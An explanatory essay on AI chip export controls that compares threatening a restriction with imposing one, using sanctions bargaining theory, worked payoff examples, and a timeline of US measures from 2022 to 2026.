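# Threatening or imposing export restrictions on AI chips: which preserves more bargaining power

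## What it means to threaten or impose a chip restriction

An export restriction on AI chips is a government rule that bars firms from selling certain processors to buyers in another country, or requires them to get a licence first. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It can do so because American companies design the leading chips, and because chipmakers abroad rely on American tools and software. A government in that position can threaten to cut off a rival's chips unless the rival changes some policy, and keep selling while it waits for an answer, or it can cut the rival off at once. Which course wins more concessions from the rival, and does a government that restricts early give up bargaining power it would have kept by waiting?

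People disagree about whether threatening or imposing restrictions preserves more bargaining power partly because they disagree about what chip controls are for. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the US government historically never treated export controls as bargaining tools, and that trading them for economic concessions makes allies and rivals doubt that any control will last. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the best American chips are "simply not for sale" to China. Others want the sales to continue. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports the view that lifting controls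 could make Chinese buyers more reliant on American firms, and a threat to restrict sales gets its force from that reliance.

The effect of time is also disputed. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, wrote in *All In* that the October 2023 controls were a bet that time and innovation favoured the United States, even as China hurried to replace American technology. If that bet fails, a ban may have given Chinese chipmakers the customers they lacked. But a threat held too long could also lose its value before anyone carries it out.

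### Threats, impositions and concessions

Most of the terms used here come from research on economic sanctions. The *sender* is the government that threatens or imposes a restriction, and the *target* is the government whose behaviour or capability the restriction is meant to affect. The *threat stage* begins when the sender threatens a restriction and ends when the restriction takes effect, and the *imposition stage* lasts while it is in force. A *concession* is a change in the target's policy that the sender asked for. *Leverage* is the largest concession the target would make to avoid a restriction or have it lifted.

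A government can have leverage in this sense both when it threatens a restriction and after it imposes one. The two courses can therefore be compared directly by whether the target would give up more to keep its access to chips than it would later give up to regain it.

Suppose that country A's firms make the advanced chips that country B's AI companies use, and that B has stopped shipping a metal that A's factories need. In March, A's government announces that it will block chip sales on 1 June unless the metal flows again. The episode can end in several ways:

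- **B meets the demand.** The metal arrives in May and the chips keep flowing.
- **A drops the threat.** June comes with no metal, and A goes on selling chips anyway.
- **A carries the threat out.** June comes with no metal, and A blocks the sales. B may still concede later to have the block lifted, or it may never do so.

In the first ending, no restriction takes effect, so a researcher who counts only imposed sanctions will miss a success. That is why Morgan, Bapat and colleagues, in *Initiation of Sanctions Cases, 1945-2005 (V.4.0)*, recorded threats as well as impositions in their TIES dataset. A could also have blocked the chips in March without asking for anything, and then there would have been no threat stage.

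The codebook of one dataset on United Nations sanctions, from the Graduate Institute (2019) in Geneva, counts a statement as a threat only if it appears in a formal UN pronouncement or comes from an official in a position to bring the proposal to the UN. A press rumour would fail that test, as would much of what precedes a chip control. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US process for writing controls is slow enough to alert firms that one may be coming. Such a warning carries no demand, and the target cannot stop the restriction by conceding.

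### Coercion and denial

A sender can use a restriction for coercion or denial. *Coercion* means using a restriction, or the threat of one, to obtain a concession. *Denial* means keeping a capability from the target, whatever the target offers.

Sanctions researchers have long made this distinction, though in different ways. Nossal (1989) criticised Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott for measuring success mainly by whether the target changed its behaviour, and preferred David Baldwin's approach, which allows for several objectives and audiences. Thomas Biersteker, Marcos Tourinho and Sue Eckert later separated three purposes, which Bernatskyi (2026) summarises as coercing a change in behaviour, constraining the target, and signalling that it has done wrong. Denying chips to a rival fits the second purpose, constraint. Biersteker told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony published by openparliament.ca,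 that his team judges each purpose separately. He gave the example of the sanctions on al-Qaeda, which were largely meant to constrain the group and which nobody expected to persuade it.

The US government framed its first big chip controls as denying China a capability. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, quotes the government's aim as restricting China's "ability to obtain advanced computing chips". The quoted aim does not mention any policy that China could change to regain access to the chips.

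A ban can work as coercion or as denial. If country A's ban sets country B's AI companies back by two years but B never ships any metal, the ban has failed completely as coercion but has done what A wanted as denial. If B instead gives in, A lifts the ban and B's companies buy 100,000 chips, the coercion has worked but the denial is over. A critic who points to the missing metal and an official who points to the two-year delay may therefore agree on the facts but judge the ban by different goals.

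The two aims also call for different timing. A sender that wants a concession has to state its demand and give the target a chance to meet it. Tyler Kustra, a political scientist at the University of Nottingham, argues that a sender that wants to constrain the target will impose sanctions without warning, because stating a demand and waiting would only give the target more time to pursue the policy in dispute. With chips, the target can also use that time to stockpile. The Congressional Research Service suggests that early signs of new controls, together with temporary licences after the controls start, may have let Chinese firms stockpile both chips and chipmaking machines.

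A government can pursue both aims with the same rule, first imposing it to deny chips and later offering to relax it in exchange for concessions. US policy has moved in that direction since 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, some former officials objected to this shift, saying that earlier administrations had refused to negotiate over controls on such terms. Bargaining this way also weakens the denial, because the government wins each concession by supplying chips it was withholding.

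### Frontier chips and the firms that make them

A *frontier chip* is a processor powerful enough to fall under US export rules on chips for training and running advanced AI. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's H100 and H200 are examples.

The rules measure a chip chiefly by its *total processing performance* (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. Chips run more slowly on longer numbers, so multiplying by bit length stops a designer from getting a lower score just by quoting the speed for those numbers. Since October 2023 the rules have also used performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area.

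Firms have an incentive to design chips that fall just below a threshold. After the October 2022 rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, the company made versions for China called the A800 and H800, in which the link between chips ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. A year later the US government rewrote the thresholds to cover those too, and Nvidia released the H20, a cut-down H100 with fewer cores.

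Few companies can make a frontier chip because the work passes through several specialised industries, each with a handful of capable suppliers. Firms such as Nvidia and AMD design the chip using specialised software and send the design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The most important foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. Foundries depend on machines from a few companies. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* lists ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Lam Research, Applied Materials, KLA and Cymer, which supplies light sources, in the United States. A government with authority over one of these suppliers can hold up production in a country where it has no factories.

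### How a US control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its list of controlled goods has a separate entry for advanced AI chips. A company must apply for a licence to send a listed chip to China, and BIS decides the application with other agencies.

A chip "ban" is usually a licence requirement combined with a policy of refusing applications. An application is almost certain to fail under a "presumption of denial", as the law firm Fenwick explains, but has a real chance under "case-by-case" review. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can move a product from one policy to the other by amending a few paragraphs, as it did in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). That rule opened case-by-case review to chips with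 a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which includes Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Among other conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before they are exported.

According to the same document, the law allows BIS to issue such rules in final form without first publishing a proposal or inviting comments, so officials can choose whether to threaten a restriction before imposing it.

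Other controls apply to specific buyers. The Entity List names foreign companies and other bodies that cannot receive specified American goods without a licence. By CSIS's count, BIS added about ten Chinese companies a year between 2014 and 2018, then 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. An obvious weakness is that unlisted firms can still buy the goods denied to listed ones.

The *foreign direct product rule* extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, so Washington can restrict a chip made in a Taiwanese factory. BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, telling it that a particular sale now needs a licence. These letters are usually narrow and temporary, but BIS can issue them quickly.

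### Other parts of the supply chain

A restriction can apply to the chips themselves or to what is needed to produce them. *Where the Chips Fall* describes the United States first blocking the chips, then the tools for designing and making them, and then the components needed to build those tools. Each later step closed off a way around the one before.

Chipmaking equipment matters most to a target that wants its own factories. Restrictions can also cover design software. Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) begins in August 2022, when the US limited exports of the software needed for chips with an advanced type of transistor. Another possible target is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Some experts quoted by the Congressional Research Service regard it as a key obstacle to China's production of advanced chips. Restrictions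 can cover expertise as well as goods. The October 2022 rules also limited what American citizens and residents may do for certain Chinese chip factories.

Rented computing stayed outside the rules for much longer. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may still pay to use one over the internet, for example in a data centre in Malaysia. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power this way was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Since November 2026, however, exporters have needed a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies with headquarters in China. That is about 750 chips with the score of 16,000 calculated above.

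### The main US measures, October 2022 to November 2026

Unless an entry names another source, dates up to September 2025 come from the Congressional Research Service, and dates from then until June 2026 come from Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

- **7 October 2022:** BIS restricted advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment; part of the policy had come out on 1 September, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* recounts.
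- **December 2022:** The government blacklisted 36 more Chinese firms, according to NDTV's *A Timeline Of How The US-China Microchip War Escalated* (2025).
- **January 2023:** BIS extended the October 2022 controls to Macau.
- **17 October 2023:** BIS tightened the thresholds to catch the A800 and H800.
- **2 December 2024:** BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, and listed 140 more entities.
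- **15 January 2025:** BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips with China in its most restricted tier.
- **16 January 2025:** BIS imposed new checks on foundries and chip-packaging firms.
- **March 2025:** BIS added 42 Chinese entities to the Entity List.
- **April 2025:** The government halted sales of the H20, a date that Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China, Clearing Nvidia and AMD*, also gives, though one Congressional Research Service table has May.
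- **13 May 2025:** BIS said it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, and warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US law.
- **May 2025:** BIS required licences for chip design software, a requirement it withdrew in July.
- **July–August 2025:** The government cleared the H20 and AMD's MI308 for sale in China, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US Treasury.
- **September 2025:** BIS listed 23 more Chinese entities and ended, from 31 December, the standing permission for Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China to receive US equipment.
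- **30 September 2025:** BIS extended the controls to firms at least half owned by listed entities (the "affiliates rule"), then suspended the change for a year in November.
- **13 January 2026:** BIS announced case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips.
- **April 2026:** The Commerce Department told toolmakers to stop shipments to two Hua Hong chip plants, according to the Reuters report cited in TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026).
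- **9 November 2026:** BIS prolonged the suspension of the affiliates rule to 10 January 2027, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).
- **19 November 2026:** The rule on rented computing took effect; it also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and required licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers, as set out in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

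## Why bargaining theory expects threats to do better

The dispute over chips and metal between countries A and B follows the sequence of moves in most game-theoretic models of sanctions. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) describes this sequence. The sender makes a threat, and the target concedes or refuses. If the target refuses, the sender backs down or imposes the restriction. Some versions add a last move, in which the target concedes or stands firm under the restriction. The models treat each government as a single actor with settled preferences, and they assume a restriction hurts both sides because both lose trade.

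T. Clifton Morgan and Anne Miers attached payoffs to these endings in an unpublished but often cited 1999 conference paper. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi 2021) restates the model. Getting its way is worth s to the sender, and keeping its policy is worth t to the target. If a restriction stays in force, the sender loses cS and the target loses cT. If the target concedes after the restriction starts, the sender loses only a fraction b of cS, and the target only a fraction a of cT. Either side gets zero if it gives up the issue and no restriction takes effect.

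Suppose getting the metal is worth 10 to A and withholding it is worth 4 to B. A lasting chip ban would reduce A's payoff by 3 and B's by 10, and a short one would reduce each payoff by 30% as much.

| Ending | A's payoff | B's payoff | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B concedes to the threat | s | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B refuses and A backs down | 0 | t | 0 | 4 |
| A imposes the ban and B concedes | s − b·cS | −a·cT | 9.1 | −3 |
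| A imposes the ban and B stands firm | −cS | t − cT | −3 | −6 |

If both governments know all of these numbers, each can work backward from the last move. With the ban in force, B scores −3 by conceding and −6 by standing firm, so it would concede. A can foresee this, so if B refused, A would impose the ban and score 9.1 rather than back down and score 0. B can foresee both the ban and its own concession, so it ships the metal in May and avoids the loss of 3.

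If withholding the metal is instead worth 12 to B, B scores 2 by standing firm under the ban, so it never concedes. A would lose 3 by imposing the ban, so it would back down after a refusal and has no reason to make the threat. A imposes no ban in either case. Drezner concludes more generally that if both sides know everything and can divide the issue as finely as they like, every threat succeeds and no sender has to carry one out. B could concede beforehand whatever it would concede under a ban, and both sides would keep the trade that the ban destroys.

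### Why senders impose restrictions anyway

Governments do impose sanctions, so at least one of those assumptions must be wrong. Sanctions researchers took their explanations from work on war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why two rational governments would fight when both would be better off agreeing to the same outcome without fighting. He defended two answers, hidden information and promises that a government would have reason to break. He thought a third, issues that nobody can divide, was logically possible but less convincing.

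Hidden information matters because a government knows its own resolve better than its rival does. A cannot see how much B cares about the metal, and asking does not help, because B has reason to claim it would hold out even if it would give in. Smith (1995), in *The success and use of economic sanctions*, built a model in which only the sender is unsure, as Morgan and Miers did. In Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou's model, each side is unsure about the other, so B is also unsure whether A will carry out its threat.

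That doubt gives the sender a reason to impose restrictions. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) reports David Baldwin's argument that a message can be more believable when it brings losses to the sender, because a bluffing government would not want to bear them. Elizabeth DeSombre found something similar in American sanctions over other countries' environmental rules. In many cases the target changed its behaviour within days of sanctions starting, once it realised that the United States was serious. A short ban may therefore restore credibility that repeated warnings have worn out, though at some loss to the sender.

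Untrustworthy promises cause a different problem. B could ship the metal in May and A could still ban the chips in July. Suppose B thinks there is an even chance of that. A lasting ban would do B 10 in damage, so B expects to lose 5 even if it concedes. It will therefore give up only a policy worth less than 5 to it, whereas it would give up anything worth less than 10 if it fully trusted A. B's doubt halves A's leverage, even though A can still do the same harm.

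The target's promises may be no more credible. Fearon argues that preventive war can occur because a rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, so a declining state attacks first. The same reasoning can lead a government to deny chips. If A fears that B will use chips it gets now to build military systems that win later disputes, B has to make a promise about its future conduct, and A may not believe any such promise. A then has a reason to impose restrictions immediately, whatever B offers.

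Indivisible issues seem a weaker explanation for chip restrictions. Fearon objected that governments can usually add side payments or link one dispute to another, and that when an issue looks indivisible, the cause is often domestic politics rather than the issue itself. Chip exports are easy to divide. US rules have already divided them by performance and volume, and Washington has taken a percentage of the revenue. The concession demanded in return may be harder to divide, especially if it concerns territory or a government's hold on power.

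Some researchers explain sanctions without bargaining. In the accounts that Drezner calls domestic or symbolic, a government imposes sanctions to satisfy an angry public, favour an industry or punish wrongdoing. A successful threat is of little use to such a government, because only the sanction itself achieves these aims. Felbermayr and Morgan (2024) write that the sanctions literature has still not convincingly explained why governments use sanctions at all, and they propose a new bargaining theory to explain it.

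### A sender that cannot tell weak targets from tough ones

Morgan and Miers assume some targets are weak and some are tough. A tough target values its policy at more than the full cost of the restriction (t > cT), so it keeps the policy both when threatened and under the ban. A weak target will concede once the ban is in force. The sender knows the share p of targets that are weak, but not which type it faces.

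A weak target may still refuse at first, hoping that the sender will mistake it for a tough one and back down. If weak targets never bluffed, the sender would know that any target that refused was tough and would always back down, so a weak target would gain by bluffing. If weak targets always bluffed and the sender always imposed a ban in response, they would gain nothing by bluffing. In equilibrium, under most conditions, weak targets therefore bluff some of the time and the sender punishes refusals some of the time.

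The bluffing rate has to leave the sender indifferent between imposing and backing down. Call it r. By imposing after a refusal, the sender gains s − b·cS from each weak target and loses cS on each tough one. It breaks even when p·r·(s − b·cS) = (1 − p)·cS, which gives:

r = cS(1 − p) / [p(s − b·cS)]

The sender's rate of imposing, q, has to leave a weak target indifferent between conceding and bluffing. A successful bluff gains the target t, and a failed one costs it a·cT, so that:

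q = t / (t + a·cT)

Suppose that A threatens 100 targets, 60 weak and 40 tough, with the scores in the table. Then r is 1.2 / 5.46, or about 22%, so about 13 of the weak targets bluff and the other 47 concede to the threat. All 40 tough targets refuse. A imposes a ban after 4/7 of the 53 refusals, which makes roughly 30 bans. Only a quarter of the refusing targets are weak, so seven or eight of those bans bring a concession. The threat therefore works in about 47% of cases, while about 25% of imposed bans work.

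Weak targets make up 60% of those A threatens but only 25% of those it bans, because most of them have already given in to the threat. This is the *selection effect*. Someone who studied only the bans would conclude that A's policy fails three times in four, when about 54 of the 100 targets conceded either to the threat or to the ban.

The selection can begin even before a threat is made. Drezner points out that a sender may never threaten a government it expects to refuse, and that a target may avoid a policy because it expects sanctions. Successful threats are also easy to miss, since a government that gives in privately would rather not tell its voters, and the sender may keep quiet to spare an ally embarrassment. Estimates of the size of the effect depend on the datasets used, which differ widely in how many threats they record.

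### How much a sender gains by threatening first

The 47% and the 25% describe different groups of targets, so they can't be read as the success rates of two policies. Suppose A skipped the threat and imposed a ban on all 100 targets at once, stating its demand and offering to lift the ban in return. All 60 weak targets would concede, six more than A wins by threatening first.

Threatening first still leaves A better off. Its average score is 4.68 per target, compared with 4.26 if it bans everyone immediately. The whole difference comes from the 47 targets that concede before any ban, because A avoids the 0.9 it would lose by briefly banning each one. Weak targets are also better off, because they avoid a ban that would have ended with them conceding anyway. With these numbers, a sender that imposes early wins no fewer concessions, but it loses more in getting them.

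Bans can also have a higher success rate than threats. Suppose a lasting ban costs A 6 instead of 3, perhaps because its chipmakers depend on B's market. A is then more reluctant to impose a ban, so weak targets bluff more often. The success rate is 31% for threats and 42% for bans, because more of the targets under a ban are now weak. Most concessions still come at the threat stage: of every 100 threats, about 31 produce a concession before a ban and 17 after one. Bargaining theory gives good reason to expect most successes to come before imposition, but whether threats also have the higher success rate depends on what the restriction costs the sender.

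The success rate of imposed sanctions in this model is cS / [s + (1 − b)·cS], which is at most one half only if s is at least (1 + b)·cS. Morgan and Kobayashi's claim that imposed sanctions cannot work more than half the time therefore needs that condition. If a sender values the issue at little more than the cost of its own ban, its imposed sanctions can succeed more than half the time, because it seldom frightens weak targets into conceding early.

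A government with a more damaging restriction can impose it less often and still win as many concessions, as long as the mix of weak and tough targets stays the same. If the harm to a weak B from a lasting ban rises from 10 to 20, A imposes after 40% of refusals instead of 57%, while the share of threats that succeed stays at 47%. Morgan and Kobayashi explain that when a ban would hurt a weak target badly, the sender takes a refusal as strong evidence that the target is tough. In practice, though, a more damaging ban would probably turn some tough targets into weak ones.

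Threats stop working entirely when too few targets are weak, which in the example means fewer than about 25%. Below that, A would lose on average by imposing, even if every weak target bluffed, so all targets refuse and A always backs down.

A sender that could bind itself to punish every refusal would win all 60 concessions at the threat stage, though it would also have to impose 40 bans that fail. The US Congress has tried to make such a commitment through laws that trigger sanctions automatically. Drezner doubts that these laws are binding, because nearly all let the president waive the sanctions in the national interest, and officials can avoid making the finding that triggers them.

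### The target with sunk costs

The argument so far assumes that a target willing to concede before a ban would also concede to end one. Morgan and Miers set aside targets that would concede to avoid any ban but, once it had started, would rather endure it than give in. They found such preferences "peculiar", since a target would have no reason to end a ban that hurt it nearly as much after a month as after ten years.

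Before a ban, a target that is sure the threat is real will give up anything worth less to it than cT, the whole cost it can still avoid. After the ban starts, it has lost a·cT and cannot get it back. Conceding then saves only the remaining (1 − a)·cT, so the target will give up only something worth less than that. If the value it places on the concession, t, lies between (1 − a)·cT and cT, it will concede to prevent the ban but not to have it lifted.

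In the example, where a was 0.3, A's leverage was 10 before the ban and 7 afterwards. B's policy was worth 4 to it, so it would have conceded at either stage. Now suppose that a is 0.9, because nearly all of the damage comes early. A's leverage is still 10 before the ban, but imposing the ban reduces it to 1. Under the ban B scores −9 by conceding and −6 by standing firm, so it keeps the metal. If A bans all 100 targets at once, it wins no concessions, compared with 60 in the example.

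Morgan and Kobayashi came to suspect that such targets are common after finding little support in the TIES data for several of the model's predictions. They explain that a government restricts trade by passing a law, and firms then look for ways around it, find other suppliers, change their business or close. If sanctions cancel $3 million of trade a year, the cost to the target is therefore closer to a one-time cost of adjusting than to $3 million for every year they last. Resuming the trade may cost as much as the first adjustment, because by then firms have signed new contracts and workers have moved to other jobs. Morgan and Kobayashi suggest that both a and b are close to 1.

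Their account is a conjecture drawn from failed tests, and they did not measure adjustment costs directly. It fits an earlier finding by Morgan and Valentin Krustev that targets that give in after sanctions are imposed usually do so within months. It might also apply to chips. A Chinese AI company that rewrites its software to run on Huawei's processors pays for the work once, and would not get that money back if the United States lifted its ban. But a company that must keep paying extra for slower computing continues to lose money, so its government still has something to gain from a deal. How much leverage remains after a ban therefore depends on how much of the damage is a one-time cost and how much is recurring.

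A target of this kind should give in to a threat it believes, yet senders sometimes impose bans on such targets. Morgan and Kobayashi suggest this happens because the target may expect the sender to enforce the ban loosely, and may need some time under the ban to find out whether it will.

The sender's own payoffs can also make its threat less credible. If B will stand firm once the ban starts, A loses 3 by imposing it and nothing by backing down. B can work this out, so it has no reason to fear the threat if A wants only the metal. A has the leverage of 10 only if something besides the metal would make it carry out the threat.

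A's threat could be credible if A wants to deny B the chips. Suppose that keeping chips from B is worth 5 to A, whatever happens to the metal. A then gains 2 by imposing the ban if B refuses to ship the metal, so its threat is credible. But A would also gain 2 by imposing the ban after B has shipped the metal. B can foresee this, so it finds A's promise not to impose the ban hard to believe and sees no point in conceding.

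A's promise to keep selling chips if B concedes can be credible in two cases. The concession may remove A's reason for withholding the chips, for example if B stops the military programme that prompted A's threat. Or A may care enough about later bargains to keep its word in this one. Otherwise, a government that wants both to win the concession and to withhold the chips will struggle to win the concession, however much damage it can threaten.

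### The sanctions paradox

Drezner's explanation for the poor record of sanctions against adversaries also depends on what each side expects to happen afterwards. He argues that governments in a dispute also consider the disputes they expect to have with the same country later. A concession can give the sender something to use in the next dispute and make the target look easy to push. These effects matter a great deal between adversaries but little between allies, who expect few serious conflicts with each other. A target will therefore concede less to an adversary than to an ally that threatens the same harm.

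The same expectations make the sender more willing to impose sanctions. Backing down to an adversary would damage its reputation, and a stalemate may look like a gain if it hurts the adversary slightly more than the sender. Senders are therefore most willing to sanction adversaries, who concede least, a pattern Drezner calls the *sanctions paradox*.

To illustrate with A and B, suppose that B would also lose 7 in later disputes if it conceded, and that A would lose 5 if it backed down. B now scores −7 by conceding to the threat and −6 by standing firm under a ban, so it refuses. A scores −5 by backing down and −3 by imposing a ban it knows will fail, so it imposes the ban. This happens even though neither government has misjudged the other. If they could divide the issue, they might still find a compromise that both preferred. Drezner's model produces a lasting ban between two fully informed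 governments only when the demand is indivisible and expectations of conflict are strong.

Drezner also takes into account how much more the restriction would hurt the target than the sender. His predictions combine the two:

| | Few future conflicts expected | Many future conflicts expected |
|---|---|---|
| **Restriction costs the target much more than the sender** | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
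| **Restriction costs the target only slightly more** | Sender makes no threat | Minor concessions |

He opens his book with two cases. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, UN sanctions cost it about half of its pre-war national product, but it gave up no Kuwaiti territory until a military coalition drove it out. A year later, the United States, acting alone, imposed a far milder sanction on Israel, withholding $10 billion in loan guarantees to stop new building in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused and lost the 1992 election, and his successor accepted the terms.

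The two demands were very different, however, so the pair is weak evidence. Drezner's comparison of the two Koreas is better matched. The United States pressed South Korea in the 1970s and North Korea in the 1990s to give up their nuclear weapons programmes, and he judges that refusing would have harmed both about equally. South Korea, an ally, gave in under pressure, while North Korea conceded only after Washington added inducements.

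Disputes between adversaries are also more public than those between allies, who tend to settle quietly, so the best-known sanctions are often the ones Drezner's theory predicts will fail. This adds to the selection effect, because even among imposed sanctions, the best-known cases understate how often sanctions work.

In 1999 Drezner named China among the countries that regard the United States as a threat, and wrote that it would not concede what Japan or South Korea would. If his argument holds, Washington would probably restrict chips readily, even at considerable cost to American firms. Beijing would probably offer only minor concessions, or moderate ones if losing the chips would hurt China far more than it hurts the United States. A harsher restriction would probably help only a little, because Beijing would fear that conceding more would weaken it in the next dispute. Drezner advised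 countries using sanctions to fit the demand to the relationship, which for China means asking for something small enough that Beijing could grant it without being weaker later.

A threat still has some advantage between adversaries, since Drezner expects any concessions to come before the sender imposes sanctions, and expects imposed sanctions to end in deadlock. But the concessions at stake are small, so a sender that holds its threat in reserve may be preserving less leverage than the harm it could inflict would suggest.

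Drezner acknowledges a weakness in the theory, which treats the expectation of conflict as fixed before a dispute begins even though sanctions might change it. If a chip ban convinces Beijing that more restrictions will follow whatever it does, China will give up less in both this dispute and the next. Repeated threats could have the same effect, particularly if Washington keeps adding demands after China has met the earlier ones.

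## How leverage changes as the target builds substitutes

In the models described so far, a restriction does the target the same harm whenever the sender imposes it. In practice, the target can change its economy while it waits. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) notes that the effects of sanctions can differ greatly between the short run and the long run, depending on how well the target can reallocate its resources.

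Country B could *substitute* for A's chips by building its own chip factories, finding sellers outside A's control, or getting by with fewer chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of the third. DeepSeek built a competitive AI model on limited hardware by managing memory better and training on synthetic data. Each kind of substitution reduces what B would give up to keep A's chips. Whether A should threaten or impose restrictions therefore depends partly on which makes B substitute faster.

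### The largest concession under a threat and under a ban

Let C be the harm that a cut-off would do to B from now on. When A threatens B, *credibility* is the probability B assigns to A carrying out the threat if B refuses, and *assurance* is the probability B assigns to A not restricting exports if B concedes.

If B refuses, it expects to lose credibility × C. If it makes a concession worth x to it, it loses x for certain and still expects to lose (1 − assurance) × C, because A might cut it off anyway. B will concede as long as the second loss is no larger than the first:

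x + (1 − assurance) × C ≤ credibility × C

The largest concession B would make is therefore:

leverage under a threat = (credibility + assurance − 1) × C

If B is certain that A will impose the ban whether or not B concedes, the threat gives A no leverage, since 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. More generally, A has leverage only if the probability B assigns to a ban after refusing and the probability it assigns to no ban after conceding add up to more than 1.

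Once A has imposed a ban, B no longer has to guess whether A will act. It loses C by standing firm. If it concedes and A lifts the ban, it escapes that loss only if the relief lasts, so it will concede as long as x + (1 − chance that relief lasts) × C ≤ C. This gives:

leverage under a ban = chance that relief lasts × C

This is the threat formula with credibility set to 1. C now covers only future harm, so it excludes the harm from any one-time adjustment B has already made.

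A ban often gives the exporting country more leverage at first than a threat does. If the target trusts a promise to lift a ban as much as a promise not to impose one, the ban gives more initial leverage unless the target is already certain that the exporting country will carry out its threat. But the target may have less trust in a promise to lift a ban, because a ban can gain supporters in the exporting country who would press to bring it back.

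### An example with invented numbers

Suppose C is 100 at the start, credibility is 0.7 and assurance is 0.8. The threat has leverage of (0.7 + 0.8 − 1) × 100 = 50. If relief has a 0.6 chance of lasting, a ban has leverage of 60.

Suppose substitution shrinks C by 10% a year under a threat and 30% a year under a ban, both compounded continuously. After n years, the threat's leverage is 50 × e^(−0.1n) and the ban's is 60 × e^(−0.3n).

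| Time since the start | Leverage under the threat | Leverage under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 |
| 6 months | 47.6 | 51.6 |
| 1 year | 45.2 | 44.4 |
| 2 years | 40.9 | 32.9 |
| 5 years | 30.3 | 13.4 |

The ban and the threat give A equal leverage when n = ln(60/50) / (0.3 − 0.1) ≈ 0.91 years, or about 11 months. After that, the ban gives less leverage than the threat. If A expects B to hold out for longer than 11 months before making a deal, A does better to keep the threat.

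The result depends heavily on the gap between the two rates. If C shrinks by 15% a year under the ban instead of 30%, the ban stays ahead for more than three and a half years. If both rates are the same, whether 10% or 50%, the ban keeps its lead of a fifth forever. Fast substitution is therefore an argument against imposing a ban only if the ban speeds up substitution more than a threat does.

A can also threaten first and impose later. If it holds the threat for a year, C falls to about 90, and a ban imposed then would start with leverage of 54. By that time, a ban imposed at the beginning would have leverage of only 44. In this example, imposing early uses up leverage that A could have kept, even though a ban initially gives A more leverage than a threat.

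### Whether a ban speeds up substitution

A target may build substitutes before anyone threatens it. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a world with one dominant country, the hegemon. Other governments move first and can subsidise domestic alternatives or limit their firms' use of the hegemon's goods. The hegemon then threatens to withdraw its goods from anyone who rejects its demands. Its power comes from the difference between what a target gets with full access to those goods and what it gets without access. That difference corresponds to C here.

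In the simplest version, where the hegemon supplies financial services, each foreign country protects itself by cutting its ties to the hegemon completely. All of them end up worse off than they would be with neither coercion nor defences against it. This prediction is probably too extreme for most goods. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models a milder defence, in which governments set secure-supply targets in advance that are just strict enough to prevent coercion. However, that model assumes that an informal norm of resisting coercion gives the defending country a political advantage.

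If expecting coercion is enough to make governments build substitutes, a threat will erode leverage too, and imposing a ban may erode it only a little more. A government that has already decided to become self-sufficient might spend as much on its chip industry under a threat as under a ban. It could even prepare faster under a threat, because it can still import chips to stockpile and machines to equip its factories.

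A ban may also be worse because it leaves Chinese buyers with few alternatives to domestic chips, which they have little reason to buy while they can still get better American ones. Domestic chipmakers then gain revenue and experience that a subsidy might not provide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes smuggling, uncontrolled chips and rented computing as the first responses to a cut-off. It says the incentive to build a supply chain free of American technology would grow over a longer period, but that building one would be extremely difficult. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* goes further, claiming that the controls helped convince Chinese officials and companies that self-sufficiency had become necessary.

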